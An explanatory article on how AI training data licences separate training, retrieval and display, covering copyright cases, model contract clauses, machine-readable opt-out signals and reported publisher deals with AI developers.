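# Use Restrictions in AI Training Data Licences: Drafting, Testing and Enforcement

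## What a data licence can control

A data licence for artificial intelligence is an agreement in which the owner of text, images, music or a database (the licensor) lets an AI developer (the licensee) use that material on stated terms. A developer can use one document in several ways. It can train a model on the document, fetch it when a user asks a question, show the user a summary of it, or output it word for word. The owner may want to license one of these uses and refuse another. Whether the owner can enforce that refusal depends partly on what copy the developer makes at each step, and partly on what the law lets the owner forbid at that step.

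### One article, seven steps

On 21 July 2023 the Hungarian site balatonkornyeke.hu reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The site's owner, Like Company, later sued Google over answers from its chatbot, Gemini, and the case reached the European Union's highest court (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The case offers no evidence that Google trained a model on the dolphin story, but suppose a developer had licensed it for every purpose.

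The developer first has to acquire a copy. It can send a crawler (a program that downloads web pages), take a feed from the publisher, or find the page in a collection that someone else assembled. Each route leaves a file on the developer's machines that the developer can delete. The publisher may spot a crawler in its server logs, but it cannot see a copy that arrived through a third party.

When a developer stores the file, its engineers strip out the menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, merge the text with millions of other documents and keep backups. The dolphin text may therefore end up in a raw archive and in several versions of a cleaned dataset. The developer can delete all of these copies if it has kept track of them, but outsiders cannot see them.

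Then comes pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which the developer adjusts a model's weights on a huge body of text. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a model learns in training and runs on afterwards. At each point in the article the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss, L, is high when the model gave little probability to the token that the journalist actually wrote. Software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

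w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The article passes through the computer's working memory during this update, and afterwards only the slight shift in the weights remains.

The change an article makes to a model's weights is very hard to reverse. The developer cannot isolate the article's contribution and subtract it, because every later update started from weights that the article had already changed. Deleting the file does not help either. Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a law firm's guide, compares training data to a textbook that students stop carrying once they have read it, because the model keeps working after the licence expires. Outsiders cannot see whether the article was used in training, except through the statistical tests that a later section describes.

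Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, usually to teach it a task. Developers often write new text from old for this purpose, for instance by turning an article about dolphins into questions and answers. Fine-tuning therefore produces derived documents as well as a new version of the weights, and a deletion order that names only "the article" could miss both. Fine-tuning is easier to undo than pretraining in one respect, since the developer can discard the new version and return to the earlier one, but it is no easier to detect.

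Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Engineers also call it grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To do it quickly, a developer or search engine keeps an index of the article's text in short passages, commonly with a list of numbers for each passage that lets software find others on a similar subject. Unlike training, retrieval does not change the model's weights. The European Copyright Society, commenting on the Like Company case, likewise noted that data used in this way does not generally form part of the model's learning. Once the developer removes the article's entry from the index, the next answer cannot draw on it. This is a large advantage over training for a licensor who may later want to withdraw the article. Retrieval also gives the licensor some bargaining power, because a retrieval product depends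 on continued supply. The public cannot see the index, but a citation in an answer shows that something fetched the page.

Display is the step that anyone can observe. The user sees a quotation, a summary or a link, and the copy is whatever protected text appears on the screen. The developer can stop future answers but cannot recall those it has already served. The answers can also misstate the source. Gemini's summary of the dolphin article described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long and 15 wide, and critics who feared for the animals. According to Rijo, the article contained none of this. A publisher that sells display rights also lets its name be attached to whatever the model adds.

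Memorisation is the storing of training text in a model's weights, and extraction, which many lawyers and engineers call regurgitation, is the model's output of that text. A model can reproduce exact training text when prompted, without access to the source document. It does not store text as a hard drive does, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Google's lawyer told the EU judges that nobody can completely rule out such reproduction in a statistical system, but denied that there was any evidence of it in Like Company's case, Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. Passages that recur many times in the training data are more likely to be memorised than a regional news story that appeared once. A developer can put a filter between the model and the user or try to alter the weights, but until an alteration works, the text stays in the model, visible only to someone who finds the right prompt.

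Even then, someone who gets back a sentence of the dolphin story word for word cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it came from an index or from the model's weights. This is largely why a licence that allows retrieval but forbids training is hard to police.

### Permission and promise

A data licence is both a copyright permission and a contract. As a permission, it allows acts that copyright reserves to the owner, chiefly copying. Copyright binds even people who never signed anything, but it covers only expression, and only the reserved acts. The contract can cover nearly anything the parties write into it, including deletion dates and inspection rights, but it generally binds only them.

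The difference is clearest with facts. In the Like Company case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar reasoned on 3 November 2026 that press publishers hold rights over the specific form of their articles but have no monopoly on the news itself, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). An Advocate General gives the EU judges a non-binding opinion before they rule. Any chatbot may repeat that Kozsó wants dolphins. To charge for that fact, or to make a developer hold it back for a day, Like Company would need a developer who wanted something else from it, such as a live feed, and would accept those terms to get it.

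American court opinions are in the same position. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine, could draw on about ten million uncopyrighted opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claims no copyright in the opinions, only in its own editorial additions, chiefly the headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a case. A company that sells access to the bare opinions can restrict training on them only through its terms of access. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) records in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for both copyright infringement and tortious interference with contract, which is the wrong of causing someone else to break an agreement.

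Contractual restrictions in a data licence matter most where training is lawful without permission. A developer that signs a "no training" clause may give up a use that copyright law allows and that remains open to a rival that obtained the same text lawfully without signing. Because the clause can leave the licensee worse off than that rival, the licensee will presumably want a lower price or better access in return.

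### What the courts have decided so far

In the United States, whether developers need permission depends on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two rulings from the federal court for the Northern District of California largely favoured the developers.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge held that training the Claude model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a central library compiled from pirated copies was not. The case then settled for about $1.5 billion. That figure mostly reflects the cost of bad sourcing and is a poor guide to the price of training rights, since the judge had already found training on purchased books lawful. Where a developer can buy a copy, a bare permission to train is worth little, at least before a judge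 who agrees with *Bartz*. Newspapers are somewhat better placed than book publishers because they can keep their archives behind a paywall and attach terms to every subscription.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama model, also ended in a win for the developer. The judge found the training highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. But he declined to rule that AI training is fair use in all cases, and Sidley stresses how much the outcome depended on the plaintiffs' failure to produce evidence of market harm. A publisher that can document readers using a chatbot's answers instead of its articles would bring a stronger case. Neither Californian judge accepted the loss of training fees as a harm in its own right.

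The litigation against ROSS went the other way on that last point. ROSS's contractor wrote roughly 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions graded by relevance. Its drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes were plainly the source of the matching questions. He also held that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against ROSS, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used that data to train its own tools (Ballard Spahr, 2025). If other courts follow him, every training licence that a publisher signs will be evidence that the market exists.

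On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the judgment for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had presented the dispute as being about the future of legal technology. Judge Montgomery-Reeves answered that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which the headnotes were original enough to protect and ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw.

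This is the best American authority that licensors have, but its reach is uncertain. ROSS's tool returned passages from existing opinions and generated no new text, so chatbot makers will argue that their own use is far more transformative. The ruling does not bind courts in California, and it may not be final in its own circuit. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that ROSS requested more time to seek a rehearing. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS then urged the full court to take the case, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn. For now, a developer has a strong reason to pay for a licence if it wants to train a rival product on someone's editorial work, and a weaker one if its product serves some other market.

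GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in its favour. The court found that the weights of ChatGPT's models 4 and 4o reproducibly contained the lyrics, and held that such memorisation is reproduction under copyright law (HLC, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). It also held that the German exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns, did not excuse the memorisation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the appeal was still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in August 2026 (Reed Smith, *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*,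 2026).

If the ruling survives, a training licence would have to cover both the act of training and the continued existence of the model, for every work that the model can reproduce. If the licence expired while the model stayed in service, the developer would be holding an unlicensed copy. The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, though that judgment is not final either. It ordered the company to stop reproducing six works for training in the United States and to stop storing them as parameters (weights), as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reported.

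Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) dispute this reasoning in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google. They argue that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, so training as such cannot count as reproduction. But one can accept their account of training in general and still think that a model that outputs a whole lyric on request contains that lyric in some sense the law should care about. The Munich theory also gives little help to the owner of a text that no one can extract from the model, and most news articles are probably in that position.

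Szpunar's opinion in the Like Company case gives European licensors more reason to focus on chatbots' answers than on training. He regards the training questions as hypothetical in that case, but adds that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works unless publishers opt out. Rijo notes that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a freely readable article carries an implied licence for chatbots. Szpunar treats retrieval more strictly, saying it can infringe if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The EU judges have yet to rule and may disagree with him.

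The dolphin answer probably passes his test, because the article was free to read and the summary, which included invented details, did not follow the article's wording. If Like Company wants a say over such answers, it would have to get it by contract.

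## How contracts separate training, retrieval and display

Contracts separate training from retrieval mainly in the grant clause, the part of a licence that lists what the licensee may do. Suppose a developer asks Like Company for the right to "use the content to develop, operate and improve its products and services, worldwide". A site owner who had only search answers in mind might sign this, although "develop" and "improve" cover training, "operate" covers retrieval and display, and the clause doesn't limit which products.

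### The grant clause, term by term

The wordings below are illustrations, not quotations from real deals.

| Term | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Defined uses | "Use in connection with AI" permits training, retrieval, display and the sale of derived datasets | "Retrieve passages to answer a user's question" permits retrieval alone; display needs its own line |
| Models and products | "Licensee's models" permits use in every future model | "Model X, as offered in Product Y" permits no successor without a new grant |
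| Purpose | "Any business purpose" permits a rival news service | "To answer questions from users of Product Y" rules one out |
| Term | "For the term, and afterwards as embodied in models" permits indefinite use of trained weights | "Until 31 December 2028" ends retrieval; a training licence must also settle the model's fate |
| Territory | "Worldwide" permits copying, training and service anywhere | "Users in Hungary; storage in the EU" fixes two places separately |
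| Sublicensing | "Affiliates, contractors and partners" permits copies at resellers and model suppliers | "Hosting contractors acting only for Licensee" permits copies at the cloud host and nowhere else |
| Reserved rights | Silence lets the licensee argue that the grant implies a neighbouring use | "Licensor keeps every right not granted here" blocks that argument |
| Future technology | "By any means now known or later developed" permits methods that nobody has invented yet | "By the methods in Schedule A" permits a new method only after an amendment |

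The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association for online advertising, breaks defined uses down further in its *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025). The possible grants include analysing the content for a narrow purpose, reproducing and disclosing it, combining it with other material, and preparing derivative works. The right to prepare derivative works needs care because a publisher may grant it so that a chatbot can write summaries, and the developer may then read it as permission to write training examples from the same articles.

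Naming the model matters most in a training licence. Sidley advises the parties to specify which model versions the developer may train, whether the licence extends to commercial products, and whether it covers fine-tuned derivatives. Developers will resist a licence limited to one named model, because they replace their models often and the licence can be out of date within a year. One compromise covers successor models within the same product but requires a new negotiation for new products.

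A fixed term affects each use differently, because a developer can delete articles from a retrieval index but cannot remove them from trained weights. An end date in a training licence therefore limits only new training runs, unless the contract requires the developer to retire the model.

Territory is hard to define for a similar reason. The IAB defines it as the region in which the parties may use AI tools, outputs or advertising campaigns. That suits retrieval, where the user has a location, but a developer can train in one country and serve users in another. The Munich order against Suno, which reached training in the United States, shows that a court may consider both places. A drafter should state separately where copying, training and service may happen.

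Media contracts have long used the phrase "now known or later developed" because silence about new technology leads to lawsuits. In 2001 a federal judge in New York refused to stop Rosetta Books, an e-book start-up, from selling digital editions of novels whose authors had licensed them to Random House "in book form". Many old agreements with freelancers and photographers do contain the broader phrase. A publisher that relies on it to license an archive for AI is assuming that training counts as a new medium for the work, but a contributor could reasonably argue that it is a different kind of use. The warranty that Sidley recommends, in which the data provider confirms that it has sufficient rights, puts the cost on the publisher if that assumption is wrong.

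### A model clause and six hard cases

Here is a first attempt at a clause that allows retrieval and display but forbids training:

> *Permitted uses.* Until 31 December 2028, Licensee may (a) store the Articles in a search index, (b) supply passages from them to Model X when a user of Product Y asks a question, and (c) show that user a summary or short excerpt with a link to the Article.
>
> *No training.* Licensee shall not use the Articles, or anything derived from them, to train any model, and shall not allow anyone else to do so.
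>
> *Reserved rights.* Licensor keeps every right that this clause does not grant.

The wording would handle the ordinary case well enough, but problems arise from what the system keeps and what the developer later does with that material. A later section covers how short a "short excerpt" must be.

A retrieval index keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each passage. Storing embeddings surely falls under the index permission, since this kind of index cannot work without them. The licensee may also want to tune the embedding model on the Articles so that it searches them better. Tuning changes a model's weights, so the clause forbids it, even though the tuned model generates no text and many publishers would not object. Caches, the copies a system keeps to save time, can hold the fetched page, the finished answer, or the model's intermediate calculations for a passage, and the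 clause sets no time limit on any of them. A cached answer could therefore go on repeating a libel for days after the newspaper has corrected it.

Chat logs probably cause more accidental breaches than anything else on this list. When a system answers from the dolphin article, the retrieved passages may be stored in the same record as the user's question and the model's reply. Another team may later collect these records for fine-tuning without knowing that they contain licensed text. The words "anything derived from them" forbid this, but the team can comply only if the system tagged the passages when it retrieved them. Removing the passages alone is not enough, because the reply paraphrases them.

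The exposure grows when Product Y runs on another company's model, because that supplier also receives the passages. Sidley notes that a vendor's right to train on grounding data is often hard to find in its terms of service. The IAB adds that an application vendor may pass on its model supplier's promises about customer data without making any of its own.

Suppose the developer trains on synthetic data, such as twenty questions and answers that a model wrote from the dolphin article. Copyright may not help the publisher here, since the new text may carry over only facts. The contract can help, but "derived" is vague if it depends on resemblance. A better test treats text as derived if software produced it with an Article, or a passage from one, in its input. Engineers can apply that test from records, without judging similarity. The test is weaker when another model writes new questions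 from the first twenty. Extending it to every later step could bring a large part of a developer's training data under the restrictions, so a licensee can fairly ask to stop after one step.

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Under the input test, the developer may not train a smaller model on replies that Model X generated from retrieved Articles, but it may use replies generated without them. Distillation by outsiders is harder to handle, because a rival could question Product Y thousands of times and train on the answers. The promise not to "allow anyone else" might then put the licensee in breach without its knowledge. A careful licensee will offer to ban distillation in its user terms and make reasonable efforts to detect bulk querying, and a licensor should probably accept that.

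Evaluation is the use of material to test a model. A developer might write 500 questions from the Articles and score several models on them. The test changes no weights, so the ban on training arguably does not apply. But no permission covers the test either, so the reserved rights forbid it. This prohibition is too strict for checking whether retrieval works, which any responsible operator has to do. It is about right for choosing between trained versions of a model, because the Articles would then shape the product without entering its training data.

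The last case is an agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps and may keep notes between sessions. A user's research agent reads the dolphin article in 2028 and saves two sentences about it. In 2029, after the licence has ended, the agent reads the note again. The developer has not touched the index, the weights or the original passage. It is not obvious whether the licence should allow this. A note in one person's account resembles a reader's notebook, and few people would want a publisher to control it. A memory shared among all the agent's users is in effect a second index and should follow the same rules as the first.

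A revised clause could deal with most of this:

> *Derived Material* means anything that software produces from input that includes an Article or a passage from one. *No training.* Licensee shall not use the Articles or Derived Material to set or change the weights of any model, or to choose between models, except that Licensee may test retrieval in Product Y. Licensee shall forbid its users to do so and take reasonable steps to stop them. *Storage.* Licensee shall tag each passage on retrieval, clear cached copies within 24 hours of a notice from Licensor, and delete the index and any memory shared between users when the licence ends.

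The definition of "Articles" may leave the largest remaining gap. If it covers only the files that the publisher delivers, the developer can train on the same text from its own web crawl, where the law permits that, without breaching the contract. The publisher then has a much weaker promise than it may think. If the definition covers the works themselves, wherever the developer finds them, the developer must search its whole training collection for the publisher's text, including copies on other people's sites. Developers will object to the cost of that search.

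### Advice for publishers, developers and libraries

Drafting advice varies with the client. The IAB's playbook, written with the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, addresses its section on content licences mainly to publishers. It recommends that they define the grant narrowly, and its example of a sensible split matches the model clause, which prohibits training but allows retrieval and combined summaries. It also recommends a right to end the licence, or the attribution, if the publisher no longer wants its name associated with the product. The appendix of definitions is less useful because it covers training data and scraping but not embeddings, logs or memory. The parties would have to settle the hard cases themselves.

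Sidley addresses companies that build or deploy AI, so it focuses on the opposite risk, that a publisher will cut off access. It suggests uptime guarantees, step-in rights if a source revokes access, and terms that let the company move to other sources. A notice period of some months is the obvious compromise between a publisher who wants to leave at will and a developer who wants uninterrupted service. Sidley also warns that older database licences often did not anticipate systems that put retrieved records into generated text, which is quite different from a person reading them, so licence holders should check before connecting a model.

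University libraries hold many such licences. The library is the licensee, but its students and researchers use the material. A publisher's blanket ban on "use with AI tools" covers acts as different as a student pasting an article into a public chatbot, a research group running a classifier over ten thousand abstracts on the university's own machines, and the library adding a search tool that summarises results. Of these, only the student's act gives the text to a company that may keep it and train on it.

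A library clause narrower than a blanket ban would let authorised users put licensed articles into tools whose suppliers neither train on the inputs nor keep them. It would also let researchers train models for their own study, so long as nobody outside can extract the articles from those models. The IAB's comparison of product types suggests that the condition on suppliers is practical. Model providers generally agree not to train on an enterprise customer's information without consent, though most do not offer this in the standard terms of their public products. A library that signs the blanket ban may give up text mining that copyright law would have allowed, much as a developer does when it signs a "no training" clause.

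A university that licenses out its digitised collections or its press's books should read the advice for publishers, and especially check whether its authors ever granted it AI rights.

### Machine-readable versions

Most websites never negotiate with a developer. They have traditionally relied on robots.txt, a text file listing the pages crawlers should avoid, which crawlers obey voluntarily. The file was designed to control access, so a website can use it to ask a crawler to stay out but cannot easily use it to set conditions on what the crawler's owner does with the pages it collects. Three newer vocabularies are meant to let websites distinguish between different uses.

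RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a machine-readable licence file with separate labels for training, input to a model, inclusion in a retrieval index and ordinary search. A publisher can also limit the licence by country and type of user, set a price per crawl or per use in an answer, and require usage reports. Editors from Condé Nast, Yahoo and Ziff Davis, among others, worked on the specification. RSL Collective said in *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament that more than 1,500 publishers, brands and other bodies had adopted the standard. The Internet Licensing Collective, whose payments to publishers are covered in the next section, runs the standard's website.

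The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use, which are AI training, AI use and search. It is a September 2026 draft that does not have consensus and is due to expire in March 2027. The April version had labels for only training and search. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group is close to settling the definitions of training and search but still strongly disagrees about everything that happens when a model answers a question.

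Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, launched its Content Signals Policy in September 2025. The policy has three signals: search, ai-input and ai-train. For each one, "yes" allows the use, "no" refuses it, and omitting the signal expresses no preference (Cloudflare, 2025). *Content Signals*, documentation from the software vendor Lumar, reports that more than 3.8 million domains carried the signals by default, but that no crawler had committed to honouring them as of July 2026.

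The model clause translates into each vocabulary in a line or two:

```
RSL:         <permits type="usage">search ai-index ai-input</permits>
             <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
IETF draft:  train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y
Cloudflare:  search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no
```

These look like three spellings of one instruction, but the categories underneath do not line up.

| Use of an article | RSL 1.0 | IETF draft | Cloudflare |
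|---|---|---|---|
| Training a text generator | ai-train | train-ai | ai-train |
| Training a model that only ranks or classifies | ai-train | Outside train-ai | ai-train |
| Storing it in an AI retrieval index | ai-index | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Giving it to a model to answer a question | ai-input | ai-use | ai-input |
| A user pasting it into a chatbot | Arguably ai-input | Outside ai-use | Probably outside ai-input |
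| AI summary on a search page | ai-input, not search | ai-use, not search | ai-input, not search |
| Testing a model | Named only under ai-all | Arguably ai-use | Unclear |

Keller and Thomson define training, the second row, as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", and exclude models that only classify, rank or score. ROSS's tool found passages in existing opinions and generated no text, so an IETF training refusal on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw pages would arguably not have covered it. The search category overrides the others, so an owner who writes "train-ai=n, search=y" still allows a search engine to train models on the text, provided that the models and their outputs are used only for search.

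Small changes in wording also affect whether borderline uses count as training. The April draft described training as use in the "production or refinement" of a generative model, which might have included using test questions to decide which version to keep. The September wording is tied to the model's parameters, so it probably does not include that use.

RSL files can also have effects that a publisher does not intend. A file that lists permitted uses forbids all others, so a publisher who permits only ai-input has, on a literal reading, forbidden the retrieval index that usually supplies the input. A file with no payment terms grants its permissions free of charge, so the RSL lines above would permit retrieval for free. If a publisher prohibits ai-all and permits ai-input, two rules seem to conflict, because one gives priority to the more specific statement and the other to the prohibition.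 Listing each use separately is safer.

None of the three vocabularies has a way to name a model or product, and none has a separate label for how much text the user may see.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal, a robots.txt group named `__usage_ai-training`. It comes from an individual proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley that has no formal standing at the IETF. A rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as this signal, so a site that already blocks all crawlers must still add the new group (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

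The signal covers only training, and the companies interpret it differently. OpenAI promises to honour it for "foundational generative AI training", which leaves the position of later fine-tuning unclear. Google plans to treat it as a refusal under Google-Extended, its existing control, which combines Gemini training and Gemini grounding in one setting. A publisher that refuses training may therefore also lose its place in Gemini's grounded answers, unless it sets Google-Extended explicitly (Phillips 2026, *One Signal, Three Decisions*). Google-Extended does not govern AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers in Google Search (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). A site owner who wants the model clause's terms, retrieval without training, has to work out each company's settings separately. Phillips gives 1 February 2027 as Microsoft's start date and "early 2027" as Google's.

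Cooper regrets that the companies left out search, since two of them run nearly all of the web search market and could have made it easy to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". She is right that many publishers want this choice, but it would not settle whether a generated summary counts as search.

### Signal and signature

A signed licence binds a known developer to agreed terms, while a published signal reaches every crawler, including any whose owners have not agreed to it. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that recipients choose whether to follow a preference, and that preferences are not a security mechanism. Cloudflare tries to address this by wording its policy as a condition of access, so that a crawler that enters arguably accepts it, but it is uncertain whether a court would find a contract there. The signal has more force in the European Union, where an opt-out can remove the text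 and data mining exception. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have also signed a code of practice there that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

RSL comes closest to a contract, because a publisher can require a crawler to obtain a licence token from a server before it enters, which creates a record of who asked. A crawler's owner who ignores the RSL file leaves no such record. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, a law firm's note, describes a starting point with no way to track, enforce or manage permissions for online content.

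A publisher can change its robots.txt overnight, and RSL by default lets a crawler rely on a licence file for 30 days after reading it. A signed grant can't be changed by one party alone. A signal attached to a website also doesn't apply to copies of the same article elsewhere, whereas a contract can cover those copies if the publisher's interpretation of "Articles" prevails.

A publisher's licence can contradict the signals on its website. A newspaper may refuse all training in robots.txt but sell training rights to one developer. Keller and Thomson expect an explicit agreement to prevail unless its terms provide otherwise. The publisher faces more risk when its contract forbids training but its site carries no signal, or an old one that allows training. A sentence in the licence stating that no published signal enlarges the grant prevents the developer from using the site as an excuse.

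## What public deals disclose

Publishers and developers almost never make their contracts public. They announce a deal in a press release, mention it on an earnings call, or say nothing until a reporter hears of it. Outsiders can usually learn which uses the developer bought, but only occasionally which uses the publisher refused to sell.

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker run by a public relations publication, listed more than 40 publisher deals on 26 November 2026. About one in five had a dollar figure, and for most deals at least one party had not confirmed the terms. The table covers eleven deals in news, music and film. "Reported" marks a term that comes from the press rather than the companies.

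| Parties | Date | Training | Retrieval or display | Limits stated | Payment basis | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | Dec 2023 | Yes | Summaries in ChatGPT, some from paywalled articles | Attribution and links | Reported $13m a year for three years | Fate of trained models |
| Financial Times, OpenAI | Apr 2024 | Probably | Summaries, quotes and links | "Select" material, attributed | Reported $5–10m a year | Whether the archive has its own terms |
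| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Unclear: "enhance its products" | Display in answers | News titles only | Reported $250m or more over five years | Meaning of "enhance" |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts | Excerpts are "short" | Reported $20–25m a year | Length of an excerpt |
| Universal, Udio | Oct 2025 | Yes, for a new model | Users make songs inside the service | Songs stay in the service | Settlement plus licences | Amounts; artists' shares |
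| Disney, OpenAI | Dec 2025, ended Mar 2026 | Reported as excluded | Users generate clips of characters | No actors' faces or voices | Disney planned to invest $1bn | Wording of the exclusion |
| Publishers, Google | From Dec 2025 | Google sought it in June 2026 | Gemini and Google News | None found | Cash, amounts unknown | Whether anyone granted training |
| News Corp, Meta | Mar 2026 | Reported yes | Meta's chatbot | None found | Reported up to $50m a year | What decides the amount |
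| Reach, Amazon | Mar 2026 | Unclear | Alexa | None found | By use | Rate; what counts as a use |
| Condé Nast, Meta | Reported Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None found | Unknown | Nearly everything |
| Internet Licensing Collective, Yahoo | Nov 2026 | Not among the reported paid uses | Grounding, retrieval and display | Covers Yahoo Scout | Blanket fee linked to revenue | The percentage |

### News publishers and OpenAI

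Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider, made the clearest early disclosure in December 2023, when it announced its deal with OpenAI. It said that ChatGPT would show users summaries of its articles, including some normally behind a paywall, with attribution and links, and that OpenAI would also use its content to train models. The reported term is three years, so the deal would end in December 2026 unless the parties renew it. The announcement did not cover what happens then to the models trained on the articles.

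The Financial Times described its April 2024 deal with OpenAI a little more vaguely. It said ChatGPT users would get attributed summaries, quotes and links, and that incorporating its journalism would make OpenAI's models more useful. The second statement sounds like training, but it could also describe retrieval.

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the Times of London, was vaguer still. It said in May 2024 that OpenAI could display its content in answers to users' questions and use it "to enhance its products". That phrase would very likely cover training if it appeared in a grant clause, as "improve" would. But it comes from a press release, and the contract may define the permission more tightly. News Corp did say that the deal covers only its news titles and not its other businesses, which include the book publisher HarperCollins, whose agreement with Microsoft is discussed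 in the next section.

Reported prices vary widely. OpenAI was offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024, according to the British trade title Press Gazette, while News Corp's deal works out at about $50 million a year. In September 2026 the publisher of the Times of India reportedly signed for about $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group for about $3 million.

The amount of text can't explain all of this. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) notes that individual deals go mostly to national or global brands, which are also the publishers most capable of suing. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, told CNBC in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI developers to pay, and if they didn't, "we'll sue you". The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing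 a commercial deal in May 2026. Some of the money is probably paid to end or avoid lawsuits, so dividing a deal's total by the number of articles would not give a price for training rights.

A link back to the article is the condition that publishers mention most often, and it has lost much of its value. Brookings reports that publishers with deals at first got many more clicks from AI products than those without. By the last quarter of 2025 this advantage had essentially gone, as click-through rates fell sixfold. Only a third of users say they consistently follow the source links in AI search answers, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. A publisher that accepted a lower fee in 2024 because it expected traffic may have made a poor bargain, even if the developer has kept every promise.

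### Amazon, Meta and Google

Like Axel Springer, The New York Times was clear about the uses its deal covers. In May 2025 it said that Amazon would show summaries and short excerpts of its journalism in products such as the Alexa assistant, and would train its own foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the material. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the deal is reportedly worth $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times was suing OpenAI when it signed, but the two positions are consistent because its complaint is about copying without permission or payment. The Amazon deal is also evidence of the market for training rights that the trial judge in the ROSS case took into account.

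Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, licensed its content to Amazon in 2026 for Alexa and the Nova model, and Amazon pays according to use. The deal looks more like a retrieval licence than a training licence, because Amazon can count how often it fetches an article to answer a question, but nobody can count how often a trained model draws on one. The public description would fit either, and its mention of Nova might suggest training.

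Two accounts of Meta's news deals imply different uses of the content. In December 2025, Meta signed seven multi-year agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, describes these as a way to incorporate the publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which implies training. Everything-PR describes them as supplying real-time news to Meta's assistant, with links, which implies retrieval. The agreements could cover both uses, as News Corp's March 2026 deal reportedly does for archive and new articles.

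Jon Roberts, the chief innovation officer of People Inc., has called its agreement with Meta a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". The phrase describes the pricing more than the permitted uses. On its third-quarter earnings call, People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, without giving separate figures for them. USA Today Co. told investors in April 2026 that its AI licensing revenue was "notable" but gave no figure, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

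Condé Nast, the owner of Vogue and the New Yorker, has disclosed even less. Its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, told about 5,000 people at an internal meeting that the company had signed with Meta, according to two of Davies's sources. It is unclear from her account whether Meta may train on the magazines. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told her that product and lifestyle journalism would suit Meta's shopping features, which would make retrieval the more valuable right.

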